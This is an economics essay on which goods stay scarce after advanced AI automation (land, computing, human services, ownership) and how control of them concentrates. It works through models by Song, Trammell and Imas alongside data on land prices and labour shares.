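# Which scarcities would outlast advanced automation, and how control of them concentrates

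## What scarcity means when machines do the work

Something is scarce when people want more of it than there is, so that one person's having it leaves less for others. Most scarce goods depend on scarce human work. Bread, for example, costs what it does partly because ploughing, milling and baking take up hours that people could spend on something else. If machines did that work, many goods would become cheap. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects scarcity to change in kind rather than disappear, and argues that any account of an economy with advanced AI should begin by asking what becomes scarce. Candidates include land, human company, computing power, the freedom to refuse a deal and the authority to make rules. Whoever controls these would have considerable power over everyone else.

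Scarcity can remain even when a product's price is near zero. *AI doesn't end scarcity. It relocates it* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) gives the example of a streaming service with a thousand titles. Showing one more film to one more household costs the service almost nothing, but the household still has only one evening. If one film fills that evening, there is no time for the others, so studios compete for viewers' hours, and whoever decides what appears at the top of the screen controls something they all want. Herbert Simon made the general point in 1971 that an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

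A second reason for caution about cheapness is that people may use more of a good when its price falls. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, counts a good as abundant only if total spending on it, price times quantity, shrinks towards nothing, which is a harder test than a low price. If the price falls by 90% and people then use twenty times as much, they spend twice as much as before, and the resources that cheapness was supposed to free go into making more of the same good. Computing looked rather like this in 2026. Interviewing Imas and the economist Philip Trammell in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, a chip for running AI models, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, although the world had far more computing power and better chips. Smarter models had made each hour on the chip worth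 more.

### Full automation, and the position in late 2026

Full automation is a state in which machines, including robots, can do every task that production needs, so human labour no longer limits output. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell sets two conditions for it: it must be technically possible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and the machines must be plentiful. People might still work under these conditions, and even earn high wages, but production would not depend on them.

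Even when machines can do a job, using them for it may not be worthwhile. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. An economy with that knowledge could still leave some jobs to people, because computing power is limited and has better uses.

By 2026 AI systems could do many kinds of screen-based work in part or entirely. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) lists data analysis, customer service, translation, software development and document review among them. AI affected freelance work early. Candelon and colleagues cite a study of more than three million job postings in which demand for translation into Western European languages fell by about 30% within months of ChatGPT's arrival. But Patel still described robotics as a problem to be solved, and Imas pointed out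 in the same interview that the share of prime-age adults in work was higher than at any time except around 2000. The technology was advancing quickly, but the economy still depended on human workers. Nobody has yet observed full automation, so we can only reason about it hypothetically.

### Bottlenecks, rents and shares

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, so adding more of the others achieves little. Candelon and colleagues describe a logistics platform that prices every delivery route in milliseconds while the lorries queue at a single loading dock, so faster software would not increase deliveries. Restrepo defines the term more strictly for a whole economy. A kind of work is a bottleneck if output can keep growing without limit only if that work also grows or its value rises without limit. Restrepo's likely examples are producing energy and feeding people. Hospitality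 and the arts probably fall outside the definition because the rest of the economy could keep growing without them, though people would miss them.

Owners of a bottleneck can usually collect scarcity rent, which is the income a thing earns above its cost of supply because it is scarce. If two identical flats cost the same to maintain but one earns three times as much because of its street, the difference is scarcity rent. A fixed supply earns this rent only while it limits how much people can get. Song shows that if each chip in a fixed stock becomes productive enough, while people want only a certain amount of what the chips make, the rent on the chips can fall to zero.

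To see who gains when machines multiply, economists divide total income into a labour share, which workers receive as pay, and a capital share, which the owners of assets receive as profit, interest and rent. Patel puts the long-run split at about 60% for labour and 30–40% for capital, while Trammell says the capital share in rich countries moves between 20 and 40%. The future split depends on how well machines can stand in for people, which Trammell illustrates with hammers and hands.

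Suppose ten workers use ten hammers, and in a day each worker earns $6 and each hammer earns its owner $4. Income is $100 and the capital share is 40%. Now the owners double the number of hammers. There are still only ten workers to use them, so the new hammers add only a little output. Say income rises to $120, the daily rent on a hammer drops to $1 and the daily wage rises to $10. The owners' income has halved to $20, and the capital share has fallen to about 17%. Hammers and workers are gross complements, which means the input that becomes more plentiful takes a shrinking share of income.

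If the hammers are replaced with robots that can each work alone, the twentieth robot is as useful as the first. When the number of robots doubles, each robot still earns $4 and each worker still earns $6, but the capital share rises from 40% to 57%. With a thousand robots it is nearly 99%, though wages have not fallen. Here the two inputs are gross substitutes, and the more plentiful one takes a growing share. Trammell thinks that labour and capital have been complements so far and would become substitutes under full automation. Restrepo's model gives a similar result, in which wages stay above zero while the labour share goes to zero.

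It would be hasty to blame AI for the recent fall in the American labour share, though the figures can look like the start of this. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that the labour share in the nonfarm business sector was 66.2% in late 1960 and 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at 52.8% a quarter later. The decline began in 2001, as the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr noted in a speech that EconoTimes covered in *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). Roytburg, in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), quotes the economist Gregory Daco, who says the recent productivity gains also predate AI. Imas mentioned research that finds no fall at all when the accounting rules stay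 the same over time.

Owning an asset involves an income right, which is the right to receive what the asset earns, and a control right, which is the right to decide how it is used. Different people can hold these two rights, and shares of income measure only the first. If a government owned every robot through a sovereign wealth fund and paid each citizen an equal dividend, income from the robots would be perfectly equal, but the government would make all the decisions about what the robots do. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* treats control as the main point on which plans for sharing out the wealth differ. Trammell argues for spreading ownership itself, and not just the proceeds, because he worries that spreading the proceeds alone would not keep power widely held.

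### What might stay scarce

Seven things seem likely to remain scarce in an economy where machines do the work.

- Fixed goods are those whose supply no further production can raise, such as a particular beach or a plot in the middle of a city.
- Human presence is the time and care of a person where the buyer wants a person, and Imas expects spending to shift towards it as other things get cheaper.
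- Ownership of the machines is scarce however many machines there are, because a larger fraction for one family is a smaller fraction for the rest.
- Computing infrastructure means chips, data centres and the electricity that feeds them, and it can grow only as fast as grid connections, turbines and transformers allow.
- Exit options are what a person, firm or country can fall back on after leaving a relationship or refusing a deal.
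- Authority over rules is the power to decide what others may own, build or sell, and on any one question only one body can have the last word.
- Influence over wants is the power to shape what people come to prefer, for which rivals compete within each person's limited attention.

Economists have written far more about the first four than about the last three. Imas said that the models he and Trammell use leave out political economy, or how wealth and government affect each other, and that economic models tend to take people's wants as given. A commenter on Trammell's essay pressed both points, arguing that neither owning capital nor having a vote would protect people whose preferences something else had shaped. Although this is only an argument, it is a good reason to keep rules and wants on the list.

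The limits have different origins. Physics limits locations and, for some time at least, chips and electricity. Human presence is limited mostly by what people value, since some buyers will still want a person even when a machine can do the task perfectly well. What people value also limits positional goods, which are worth more when others have less of them or a worse version. Law or power limits who can own machines, walk away, make rules and, in large part, shape wants.

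Real cases mix these limits. Trammell calculates that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The scarcity of a city plot therefore comes from the other people nearby and the rules on what anyone may build there, and hardly at all from a shortage of land. It still matters which limit is the main one, because different things loosen each. Better technology can get more out of each chip, but it cannot give everyone the best seat in the theatre. People with the authority to remove a legal limit can do so quickly if they want to.

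### How control concentrates

Something can be scarce and still have many owners, as houses do. Consolidation means that control of a scarce thing passes to fewer people or organizations, whether by purchase, faster growth, merger, law or force.

Returns to scale favour firms that are already large. Zeytoon-Nejad points out that an AI model costs a great deal to develop and very little to copy, so a firm with many customers can spread the development cost over more people than a rival with few. Its customers also generate data that help improve the next model.

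Unequal saving concentrates wealth more slowly and requires no advantage in skill. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests nine-tenths of its income and the other reinvests half. After fifty years, the thriftier family owns about 87% of their combined wealth. According to Trammell, an economy that needs labour counteracts this concentration, because accumulating capital lowers the return on it and raises wages. Full automation would remove that effect. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) identifies a related threshold, called "automation breakaway". At present, savings from wages help to pay for new machines. Past the threshold, savings from the earnings of capital and artificial labour would be enough to maintain and expand the automated system without any savings from wages. This condition is distinct from having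 automated production, and an economy could meet one without the other.

Merger is the quickest route to concentrated control, because two owners become one on the day the deal closes. Legal exclusivity, such as a patent, licence or permit, lets one party do what the law forbids to others. Refusal of access needs no law, because the owner of something others depend on can simply decline to share it, or share it only with some. Trammell's example is the young AI company that takes money from large private investors while small savers have no direct way to invest. These routes reinforce one another, since a firm that has grown through scale can afford to buy its rivals, and it then owns more that it can refuse to share.

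Three questions apply to every item on the list: why it stays scarce when machines can make so much else; how control of it passes into fewer hands, and what slows that down; and whether it can be bought. The last question matters because votes and court rulings, unlike beaches, are not supposed to be for sale. If the scarcities that count most are like votes and rulings, a fortune might bring comfort but not much power, though the online essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* takes the opposite view in its title.

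## Land and other fixed goods in a model economy

David Ricardo argued in 1817 that economic growth would benefit landowners most, because they own the one input that nobody can make more of. Some economists expect automation to have a similar effect. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, separates the inputs that an automated economy could reproduce, such as chips and robots, from those it could not, and thinks land will probably gain value as the reproducible inputs multiply. Trammell and Patel, however, have argued that ordinary houses would lose value. In Song's model of September 2026, whether a fixed good becomes more expensive depends on what people do with the resources that automation saves them.

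### The budget and the rent identity

The model economy has three goods. Machines make the automated good, x. The fixed good, s, could be building land, a place in a favoured location or a right to use a limited facility. The third good, z, serves as money and has a price of one. People also enjoy consuming z directly, and it is the raw material for making x, so it is more like a general stock of resources than banknotes. Each unit of z yields A units of x, so A measures the machines' productivity. Firms compete freely and earn no profit, so the price of x, written q, equals its cost of 1/A. If A rises from 1 to 100, the price of x falls from 1 to 0.01.

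Each person starts with m units of the money good and e units of the fixed asset, which has a price of p. Spending cannot exceed wealth:

qx + ps + z ≤ m + pe

The last term matters because a rise in the price of land makes land dearer for everyone and also makes its owners richer. A person's satisfaction, or utility, is

U = v(x) + β log s + γ log z

Here v(x) is the benefit from the automated good, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The weights people put on the fixed good and the money good are β and γ.

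People get the most from their budget when the last dollar brings the same extra satisfaction wherever they spend it. One more unit of s adds β/s to utility and costs p, so a dollar spent on s adds β/(ps). One more unit of z adds γ/z and costs a dollar. Setting the two equal gives

β/(ps) = γ/z, and therefore ps = (β/γ)z

So everyone spends β/γ times as much on the fixed good as on the money good. Now add this up over the whole population, with capital letters for totals. People together use all S units of the fixed good, so they spend pS on it. The economy has M units of the money good. Making the automated goods uses up qX of them, and people consume the remaining M − qX. The result is

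pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

Suppose β and γ both equal 1, there is one unit of the fixed good, and M is 10. The formula becomes p = 10 − qX. At first the automated good costs 1 and people use four units, so they spend 4 on it and the fixed good costs 6. Then better machines cut the price of the automated good to 0.25. If people still use four units at that price, their spending drops to 1 and the price of the fixed good rises to 9. If they use sixteen units, they still spend 4, and the price of the fixed good stays at 6. If they use twenty-four units, they spend 6, and the price of the fixed good falls to 4.

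Song proves that the price of land cannot run away in this model and that the market clears at exactly one price. A higher price makes landowners richer, and richer landowners want more land. But they spend only part of each extra dollar on it, so a higher price always reduces the demand that supply cannot meet.

### The curvature test

Whether people respond to a price cut by spending less or more depends on how quickly they tire of the automated good. Song measures this with the relative curvature of v:

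ρ = −x v″(x)/v′(x)

Here v′ is the benefit of one more unit, and v″ is the rate at which that benefit changes. So ρ is the percentage by which the benefit of one more unit falls when a person has 1% more of the good. Someone who has ten shirts and hardly any use for an eleventh has a high ρ for shirts.

The dividing line is ρ = 1. Suppose the price halves and people respond by buying twice as much, so their spending does not change. At the best choice, the value of one more unit must change in proportion to the price, so it must halve too. When ρ is 1, doubling the quantity halves that value exactly, so people have no reason to buy more or less. When ρ is 2, doubling the quantity cuts that value to a quarter, which is too low to justify the new price. People therefore buy less than twice as much, spend less in total and bid up the fixed good with what they save. When ρ is below 1, the last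 unit is still worth more than it costs after the quantity doubles, so people buy more than twice as much, their total spending rises and the fixed good becomes cheaper. Song derives the test for an economy of identical people, but the identity above also holds when their wealth differs.

Song checked the test by simulation, giving each person ten units of the money good and raising productivity from 0.1 to 10,000. With ρ at 1.8, the price of the fixed good rose from about 2.8 to 9.9. With ρ at 1, it did not change. With ρ at 0.6, it fell by 3.7 to near zero, because people spent almost everything they had on the automated good. All of Song's numbers come from simulations of invented economies, which Song calls "theorem audits, not calibrated forecasts". They confirm the algebra but don't show which value of ρ describes real people.

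Computing is the obvious place to look for an example, and the evidence from it is mixed. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) shows that information technology's share of American value added has stayed in the low single digits since 1985, although computers are now everywhere. Jones explains that "rapid price declines dominate". In Patel's interview, Trammell gave a gloomier account of the same history. He said the value of computation halves every 18 months because we run out of uses for it so fast, and that pattern sounds like a high ρ.

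AI may be different. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) predicts that total spending on AI inference (running trained models) will rise as the price falls, because cheaper computation makes new uses worthwhile. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. Spending per unit of output must therefore have fallen by almost nine-tenths a year, even as total spending more than doubled. The spending estimate includes research and the training of new models, so part of the money is a bet on future demand that may not appear.

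New products complicate the test further. Trammell imagined an economist in medieval Mongolia who tried to predict the effects of automation while assuming that the range of goods would never change. The economist might have expected people to have their fill of horses, yoghurt and yurts, and to spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people spent it on things that no Mongolian had heard of. Song's model has only one automated good, with a fixed v, so a steady supply of inventions would have an effect in it similar to that of a low ρ. People would always have new machine-made things to buy, so they would have less money left to bid for land.

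### Who gets the fixed good

The price says nothing yet about who ends up with the land. Suppose that people have settled how much of the automated good they consume. With the same β and γ for everyone, Song shows that a person's share of the fixed good, u, is a weighted average:

u = (1 − δ)μ + δε, with δ = β/(β + γ)

In this formula, μ is the person's share of all purchasing power left after buying automated goods, not counting the fixed asset, and ε is the person's share of that asset.

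In the example economy, after the price has risen to 9, a person with 10% of the remaining purchasing power and 30% of the land has 0.9 in money and 2.7 in land, or 3.6 in total. Because β equals γ, the person spends half of that, 1.8, on the fixed good, which buys 0.2 units at a price of 9. The person therefore uses 20% of the land, the average of 10% and 30%, and rents out the other 10% they own.

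The formula does not include the price of land. A tenant with 10% of the purchasing power and no land gets 5% of the land whether it costs 6 or 9, because in this economy land becomes more expensive only when people have more left over to spend on it. So a rising land price does not by itself reduce the tenant's share of land, but a fall in the tenant's share of purchasing power would.

The formula also implies that dividing land ownership equally can make access to land less equal. Suppose a surgeon has 80% of the purchasing power and 20% of the land, and a retired farmer has the reverse. Each gets the use of half the land. If the government then divides ownership equally, the surgeon's share of use rises to 65%, the average of 80% and 50%, and the farmer's falls to 35%. Access becomes less equal because the farmer's extra land had been making up for a lack of money. If the surgeon had started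 with 80% of both, the same reform would have made access more equal by cutting the surgeon's share from 80% to 65%.

Song puts this as a decomposition. Let H be the sum of squared gaps between people's actual shares and equal shares, so that a higher H means more inequality. Then

H(u) = (1 − δ)²H(μ) + δ²H(ε) + 2δ(1 − δ)Ω

The term Ω is positive when the same people hold a lot of both money and land, and negative when the holdings offset each other. In a simulation with 200 people, fully equalising land halved the Gini coefficient of access, a measure of inequality in which 0 means equality, from 0.2345 to 0.11725 when the people with more money also had more land. When the two holdings exactly offset each other, the same reform raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.11725. Real societies are probably much closer to the first case, because people with high incomes tend to own more property.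 But determining which case a society is closer to requires data on who holds both, not just separate statistics on land and income.

Giving money to poorer people does not necessarily make a fixed good such as land cheaper. The price changes only if the recipients would spend a different share of the money on the good than the people who gave it up would have. If everyone has the same tastes and already has all the automated goods they want, a transfer changes who gets the land but not its price.

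A government could also take the fixed good off the market and allocate it using points that people may not sell. Equal points give everyone an equal share, but someone who cares little for a sea view cannot trade it for something they would prefer. Song finds that points produce the greatest total satisfaction only if people receive them in proportion to how much they value the good, and a government would have difficulty finding that out. Market demand reflects how much people want something, but only to the extent that they can pay. Whether points or markets do better depends on how purchasing power relates to ownership.

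### When a stock of computers earns a rent

Computers resemble land when nobody can build more of them quickly, but the rent on a fixed stock of them can still fall to zero.

To see how, suppose that firms make the automated good by combining a fixed stock of computers, K, with an amount F of the money good:

X = A · K^η · F^(1 − η)

Under competition, the owners of the computers receive a share η of the firms' revenue, where η is between 0 and 1. The suppliers of F receive the rest, so the computer owners earn η/(1 − η) times F. Suppose that people want a certain amount of X and no more. As productivity A rises, firms can make that amount with less F, and the computer owners' income shrinks in proportion. If η is one half, their income equals F, and every doubling of A cuts both F and their income to a quarter. This happens even if no more computers are built, because the existing ones become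 so productive that there is more computing than anyone needs.

A limit on throughput, the amount of output in a given time, works differently. Suppose a permit allows a data centre to answer only a fixed number of requests a day, however good its chips are. If buyers want more than that in total, they bid against one another until the price rises far enough above the cost of production to bring demand down to the limit, and the data centre's owner keeps the difference.

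Rent, the difference between the market price and the cost of production, can grow as production becomes cheaper. The price people will pay for one more unit is its benefit, v′(x), divided by the benefit of one more dollar, γ/z. Suppose γ is 1, a typical person has 10 units of the money good and an equal stake in the data centre, and the permit allows one unit each, at which point v′ is 0.5. If a unit costs 1 to make, the person has z = 9 units of the money good left to consume, so the price is 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, of which 3.5 is rent. If the cost falls to zero, z is 10 and the price rises to 0.5 × 10 = 5, all of which is rent.

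Song's simulations show the same contrast. The rent on computers fell from 64.28 to less than 0.00001 with a fixed stock and limited demand, but rose from 445.50 to 606.53 with a binding limit on throughput. This difference affects land ownership because owners can spend the rent on land. In the economy with the throughput limit, a person who acquired another ten percentage points of the computing capacity would also gain about three percentage points of the land. In the economy where the rent had almost vanished, the extra computers would bring practically no land.

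Owning most of the computers brings a lasting income only if demand for them continually exceeds what can be supplied. The rising chip rents that Patel described suggest that it did in 2026, but Korinek classes chips among the goods an automated economy can reproduce and expects them to become cheaper.

### Land prices since 1870

Song's paper contains no data on land, but *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) provides inflation-adjusted house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. On average, prices hardly moved until the middle of the 20th century, and in the 1960s they were still not much higher than just before the First World War. They then rose steeply, and by 2012 a house cost about three times as much as in 1900.

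Knoll and colleagues worked out how much of the increase in house prices came from land and how much from buildings. They had long records of construction costs but few of land prices, so they inferred land prices by assuming that land makes up half the value of a house. Under that assumption, the factor by which house prices grow is the square root of the product of the growth factors for land prices and construction costs. Between 1950 and 2012, house prices multiplied by 3.3 and construction costs by 1.5, which means that land prices multiplied by about 7.5. Land's part of the rise, measured in logarithms, is 0.5 × ln 7.5 ÷ ln 3.3, or 84%. This result does not depend much on the assumed share of land, since a share of a quarter gives 76% and a share of three-quarters gives 92%. In four countries with independent records of land prices, the inferred prices followed the recorded ones closely.

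The decades since 1950 fit Ricardo's view well: manufactured goods became plentiful while land became expensive. The earlier period is harder to explain. Between 1870 and 1913 populations and incomes also grew, yet the average price of residential land stayed about the same. In Song's identity, a growing M with a fixed S should push the price up unless spending on automated goods absorbs all the growth. So either people spent their gains on new manufactured goods, or the supply of usable land was not fixed. Knoll and colleagues cite economists, including Robert Shiller, who argue that land is still plentiful and that high house prices lead to enough building to bring them down again. That describes the 19th century better than the late 20th. The price records are not enough to choose between the two explanations, because they do not show how much people spent on manufactured goods.

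House price growth also differs widely between countries. Over the long run, real prices have grown by about 0.4% a year in Germany and about 2% in Australia, Belgium, Canada and Finland. In Japan they fell for two decades while they rose elsewhere. These countries had much the same technology, so something else must account for most of the variation. The oldest figures are also somewhat unreliable, because many are plain averages that do not fully allow for improvements to houses, such as the electricity and running water added between, say, 1880 and 1940.

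Higher land prices also show up in the division of income. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, studied private-sector income in the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, after subtracting depreciation, the value that buildings and machines lose as they age. Housing accounts for the entire increase in capital's share of that income over the six decades from around 1950. The share going to housing capital rose from about 3 percent to nearly 10 percent. The share going to capital in the rest of the economy fell until the 1970s and then recovered, but ended no higher than it began.

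Thomas Piketty had attributed the rise in the capital share to owners saving more and accumulating more capital. Rognlie thinks scarcity explains it better. In his account, as land became scarcer and building more expensive, people had less housing than they otherwise would have. But they were reluctant to cut back, so the rent on each home rose by more than enough to offset the smaller quantity.

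Much of this income is imputed rent, which national accounts record homeowners as paying to themselves. Some of it is arguably a return on the owners' own work on their homes. Rognlie accepts that the figures may overstate the level of capital income from housing, but doubts that this explains a threefold increase. Housing ownership is also fairly broad, and a large part of the rising scarcity rent went to ordinary households living in their own homes. The rent on a fixed good can therefore grow for decades without going mostly to a few owners.

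### What the model leaves out

Song acknowledges that the model omits several factors that bear directly on who would hold power in an automated economy, including market power. In the model, the price of the automated good equals its cost only because new firms can always enter and undercut existing ones. A dominant firm could keep its price up while its costs fell, and the savings from automation would go to its shareholders as profit. The identity would no longer hold in its simple form, because part of the spending on automated goods would be profit instead of resources used up. The model also assumes that serving another customer uses up resources. This is true of AI inference, which takes electricity and chip time, but hardly true of a finished film or program.

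New construction would soften the results. High rents give people a reason to build, move somewhere cheaper or invest in more capacity, so S can grow when p rises. Korinek notes that expensive land has already led to land-saving inventions such as the skyscraper, and may eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth. But politics often determines whether anyone may build, and the model doesn't include politics. Homeowners whose wealth depends on high prices could prolong the scarcity by voting against new housing.

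Song's model also covers only income rights, not control rights. Someone who owned every computer in an economy where computers earn no rent would get no more land from them, but could still deny others access, see other people's data or influence the government. Song notes that analysing this power would require game theory, which studies how people act when each must consider what the others will do.

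Finally, people in the model care only about how much they have themselves, so it has no positional goods. Real people may keep competing for a larger garden than their neighbour's even after everyone has enough. The model omits the losses from this competition, so Song thinks the results understate the case for policies to correct it.

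## Human-made goods and the demand for human services

People often want a thing more when others cannot have it. Song's model leaves out this rivalry, but Imas expects it to keep some human work valuable even after machines can do it. This would benefit what Imas calls the relational sector, the goods and services that buyers value partly because a human provides them, such as a handmade suit or a nurse's care. Imas's first example is Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making to improve thin profit margins, concluded that this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas for each shop. One company's reversal is weak evidence, so the argument depends on experiments and on a theory of how people spend as they grow richer.

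### What exclusion does to a price

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, propose that owning something brings extra pleasure when somebody else wants it more and cannot get it. In their model, a person bids

b = v + α × d

Here v is the item's value in itself to the bidder, d is how much more the excluded person who wants it most is likely to value it than the bidder does, or zero if no excluded person values it more, and α is the strength of the motive. If a shirt is worth $4 to the bidder and $7 to someone who cannot buy it, and α is 0.5, the bidder offers $5.50.

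The first experiment had 118 participants in groups of four, six or eight, each of whom had earned $15 for an unrelated task. The good was a T-shirt designed for the experiment, which nobody could easily get elsewhere. Participants wrote down the most they would pay, the experimenter drew a random price between $1 and $15, and everyone whose figure was above that price bought a shirt at the drawn price. Under this rule, participants do best by writing down what the shirt is worth to them. Someone who values it at $5 may have to buy it for $7 if they write $8, or miss it at $4 if they write $3.

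In some sessions the experimenter first rolled a die to bar one, two or three people from buying. The median offer among those who remained was $5, compared with $2.50 in sessions where everyone could buy. The mean offer was $1.69 higher, an increase of nearly 50%. Imas's statement that willingness to pay "roughly doubled" is therefore true of the median but not of the mean. The exclusion took place in front of the whole group, and Imas and Madarász accept that this may have enlarged the effect.

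In a second experiment, with 274 participants, the experimenters sold one shirt to the highest bidder. When a die roll removed two people from a group of six, the remaining four bid nearly 60% more on average than six bidders did when nobody had to leave, even though removing rivals from an auction normally lowers the bids. In another version, the experimenters removed the people who had said they wanted the shirt least, and bids stayed close to their usual level. Both versions excluded the same number of people, so the increase probably depended on whether those excluded might have wanted the shirt more than the winner did.

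The third experiment tested this directly and anonymously. Online, 446 people each received $10 and said what they would pay for a print of a painting by one of the researchers, knowing that one in ten of them would have their decisions carried out. Coin flips would decide whether one, two or three strangers lost the chance to buy. Among people who knew that the strangers wanted the print at least as much as they did, the average offer was $3.67 with one stranger at risk and 68 cents higher with three. Among people who knew that the strangers wanted it no more than they did, offers did not rise. In the first group, 51% offered more as the number of strangers at risk increased, but 20% offered less.

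In the last experiment, 100 people priced the same print twice, once for a sale open to all of them and once for a sale open to a random 60. The median price rose from $4 in the open sale to $6 in the restricted one. Imas's essay says it "nearly doubles", which overstates a 50% rise. The median came close to doubling only among the 53% who preferred exclusion, rising from $5 to $9.

These are small sums for small objects, and none of the four experiments compared a human maker with a machine. A factory can also produce a limited, numbered run. Imas and Madarász mention the streetwear brand Supreme, which sells fairly ordinary clothes in limited quantities at a large markup. A taste for exclusivity is therefore a reason to hire people only if buyers think that machine-made things can never be truly exclusive.

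### Prints by people and prints by machines

Imas and Graelin Mandel, a doctoral student in behavioural science at Chicago Booth, ran an experiment in which people bid real money for art prints. Some bidders learned that a person had made the print and others that AI had, and some learned that it was the only copy and others that there were many. According to Imas's essay, being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%.

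Imas described the result differently to Patel, saying that the price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, but "With AI there's no difference". That conflicts with the written figure of a 21% increase, unless the experiment was too small to distinguish the increase from zero. Imas gives no sample size or margin of error in either account. The written figure is more specific and probably safer to use. If it is right, machine-made work loses about half of the premium for exclusivity, and a firm can still charge extra for single copies of AI-made prints.

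The premium for human work also depends on what buyers believe. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many studies in which researchers showed people the same work under different labels, and people liked it less when they thought a machine had made it. In a test described by Columbia Business School, participants generally could not tell lesser-known works by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol from AI images in similar styles, even when they felt sure they could. Anyone who passes off machine work as human can therefore collect the premium, so buyers need someone they trust to vouch for the maker.

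People may also praise human work without paying more for it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the start of a short story and told them either that a person had written it or that an AI had. Readers rated the story lower under the AI label, but they would pay just as much and do just as much work to read the rest. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

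Evidence from real markets is also unfavourable to human makers. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared sales on an image marketplace before and after it admitted labelled AI images. According to Stanford GSB, the number of images for sale soared, the number of human-made ones fell dramatically, and buyers favoured the AI images. The evidence on books is a little more favourable. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, found that more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text and that readers used these books less. But most of the gap arose because authors who used AI differed from those who did not, rather than from the AI text itself.

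The buyer's purpose may reconcile these findings. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) notes that the preference for human work is strongest for products with symbolic value, such as those that express something about their owner. A print for the living-room wall does this far more than a stock photograph for a brochure. If this explanation is right, human-made goods are a fairly small category, and Imas's case depends mostly on services.

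### From cheap goods to human services

The argument that demand for human services would outlast automation comes from the economics of structural change, which studies how work moves between industries as economies grow. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Machines made food cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services.

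A household might earn $100 and spend $60 on things machines can make and $40 on services from people. If automation halves the price of the machine-made things, everything the household used to buy now costs $70. It is $30 better off with the same pay, which economists call a rise in real income. If it spends $10 of the gain on more machine-made things and $20 on more tutoring, meals out and physiotherapy, services now take $60 of its budget. The automated sector's share of spending falls from 60% to 40%, even though it produces more than before. If tutors' pay rises as well, services take a still larger share because each hour costs more, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. As with land in Song's model, the shift toward services depends on total spending on automated goods falling when their price does.

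In the example, cheaper goods change relative prices and also make people richer, which changes what they want. Imas relies on a 2021 paper by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri, who estimate that the second effect, the income effect, accounts for over 75% of past structural change. Imas also points to American spending in 2022, when the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much higher for dining out, entertainment and education.

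The 75% figure is weaker evidence of a preference for human workers than it seems. It describes movements between agriculture, manufacturing and services, and services include banking and telecommunications, where few customers care whether a person is involved. Rising incomes moved spending into a category that happened to need a lot of labour because no machine could do the work. History offers little evidence on whether people will still want a human teacher or waiter when a robot is just as good.

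### New goods and limited time

Trammell had already taken up this question in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), a few weeks before Imas's essay appeared. Trammell accepts that even a mild taste for human work could in principle give workers nearly all the income. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and N represents the range of machine-made goods that anyone has invented. The first term can never exceed N, however large K becomes, because people eventually tire of the goods that exist.

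Suppose L stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, and K and N are both 10. Prices follow the benefit of one more unit, so the ratio of spending on machine-made goods to spending on human services is K·e^(−K/N) to L·e^(−L), or 3.68 to 0.37. Human services get 9% of spending. If K rises to 100 but nobody invents anything new, so N stays at 10, one more machine-made good is worth almost nothing, and human services get 99% of spending. If N also rises to 100, their share falls to 1%.

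Trammell expects invention to keep pace, as it has since the time of the imagined Mongolian economist. Singers' share of income is still close to zero. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of the economy, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%. More recently, the original Coca-Cola fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth because other firms kept inventing new drinks. Its share fell even though its maker, unlike workers as a whole, can hold back supply to keep the price up.

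Human services also take up customers' time. A concert takes an evening, and as machine-made alternatives improve, a person gives up more by going. Trammell doubts that many people would go back to slow, bumpy horses even if the rides were free. Human company could similarly lose customers even if its price didn't rise.

Imas replies that singers and ballerinas are the wrong examples. Much of a doctor's job is filling in insurance forms and calling drug companies, and machines could take over all of that while patients still paid extra to hear a diagnosis from a person. Education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas's claim is also more modest than the one Trammell sets out to refute in his essay. Imas argues that the relational sector can stay large even if labour's share of income falls.

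Total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share drops from 60% to 20%, total pay more than triples. If the share drops to 1%, total pay falls by five-sixths. The two economists therefore disagree mainly about how far the share will fall. For some purposes the exact share hardly matters, because, as Trammell points out, the owners of capital would have most of the influence over the future at any labour share below 5%.

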